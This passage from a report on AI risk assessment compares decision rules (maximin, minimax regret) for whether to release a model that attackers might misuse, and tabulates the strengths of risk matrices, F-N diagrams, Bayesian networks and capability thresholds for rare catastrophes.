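| Option | Misuse is negligible | Misuse is a minor problem | The model gives attackers real help |
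|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | +100 | +50 | −5,000 |
| Release to vetted users | +80 | +70 | −50 |
| Don't release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The directors can use several rules to choose between these options without probabilities. Under a maximin rule, they would choose the option with the best worst case, which is not to release. Under a minimax regret rule, they would calculate how far each option falls short of the best one in each scenario, then choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfalls are 5,000 lives for releasing to everyone, 50 for releasing to vetted users and 100 for not releasing, so they would release to vetted users. They would make the same choice if they required an option to lose no more than 100 lives in any scenario and to save at least 50 in the other two.

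The directors can also ask how likely the worst scenario would have to be to change their minds. If the only other possible outcome is negligible misuse, vetting is better than releasing to everyone unless the chance of the worst scenario is below about 1 in 250 (20 ÷ 4,970). They don't need to agree on whether the chance is 1% or 20%, since vetting is better in either case.

Jackson and colleagues suggest a related idea from the workshop, which is to use several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and look for conclusions the models share. Two models might give very different estimates of the yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard first, so the directors could buy it without settling which estimate is right. Climate scientists and weather forecasters can also give more weight to models that have predicted well. Models of AI catastrophe have no such record,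 so agreement between them is reassuring only if they don't share the same mistake.

These rules depend heavily on which scenarios go into the table. If someone adds a scenario in which vetted access leads to 10 million deaths, both maximin and minimax regret will recommend no release, however far-fetched the scenario is. Adding another, in which the directors decide against release and a careless competitor causes the same disaster instead, might change the recommendation again. The directors have to decide which scenarios are credible enough to include, which is itself a rough judgement of probability. This is easier than choosing a row in the matrix because, in the example above, "too likely to ignore" covers everything from 1 in 250 to a near certainty.

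The table below compares these methods with the matrix and the risk index.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Fitness for rare catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix | One likelihood and one consequence for each risk | A rating | Poor as the only method. Tenfold scales that reach the extremes limit ranking errors, but the rating hides the evidence and the range of outcomes. |
| Risk index | Scores for several factors and a formula | A number without a unit | Poor. Nobody can validate the formula without past cases. |
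| S-curve | A full probability distribution | The chance of exceeding each level of harm | Limited. On ordinary axes, the catastrophe is almost invisible. |
| F-N diagram | The frequency of events at each death toll | A curve to compare with a limit | Good for displaying and adding up risks of mass death, if it shows a band and the total expected deaths. It can't supply the frequencies. |
| Six-step scenario model | Scenarios, a baseline, benchmark scores and expert estimates | A spread of estimates of expected yearly harm | Useful for finding weak points in misuse scenarios. It tends to understate extreme tails and has no baseline for loss of control. |
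| Bayesian network for setting limits | Linked causes and safeguards, with many conditional probabilities | The probability of crossing a limit | Promising where pathways share causes, but the inputs are mostly expert judgement. |
| Capability threshold | A test, a pass level and a list of safeguards | A decision to add safeguards or pause | Good as an early trigger, because a company can test it before any harm. It doesn't measure the remaining risk. |
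| Decision rules for deep uncertainty | Options, credible scenarios and the outcome of each pair | The option that does acceptably across the scenarios | Good for choosing safeguards when experts disagree, but sensitive to which scenarios people include. |
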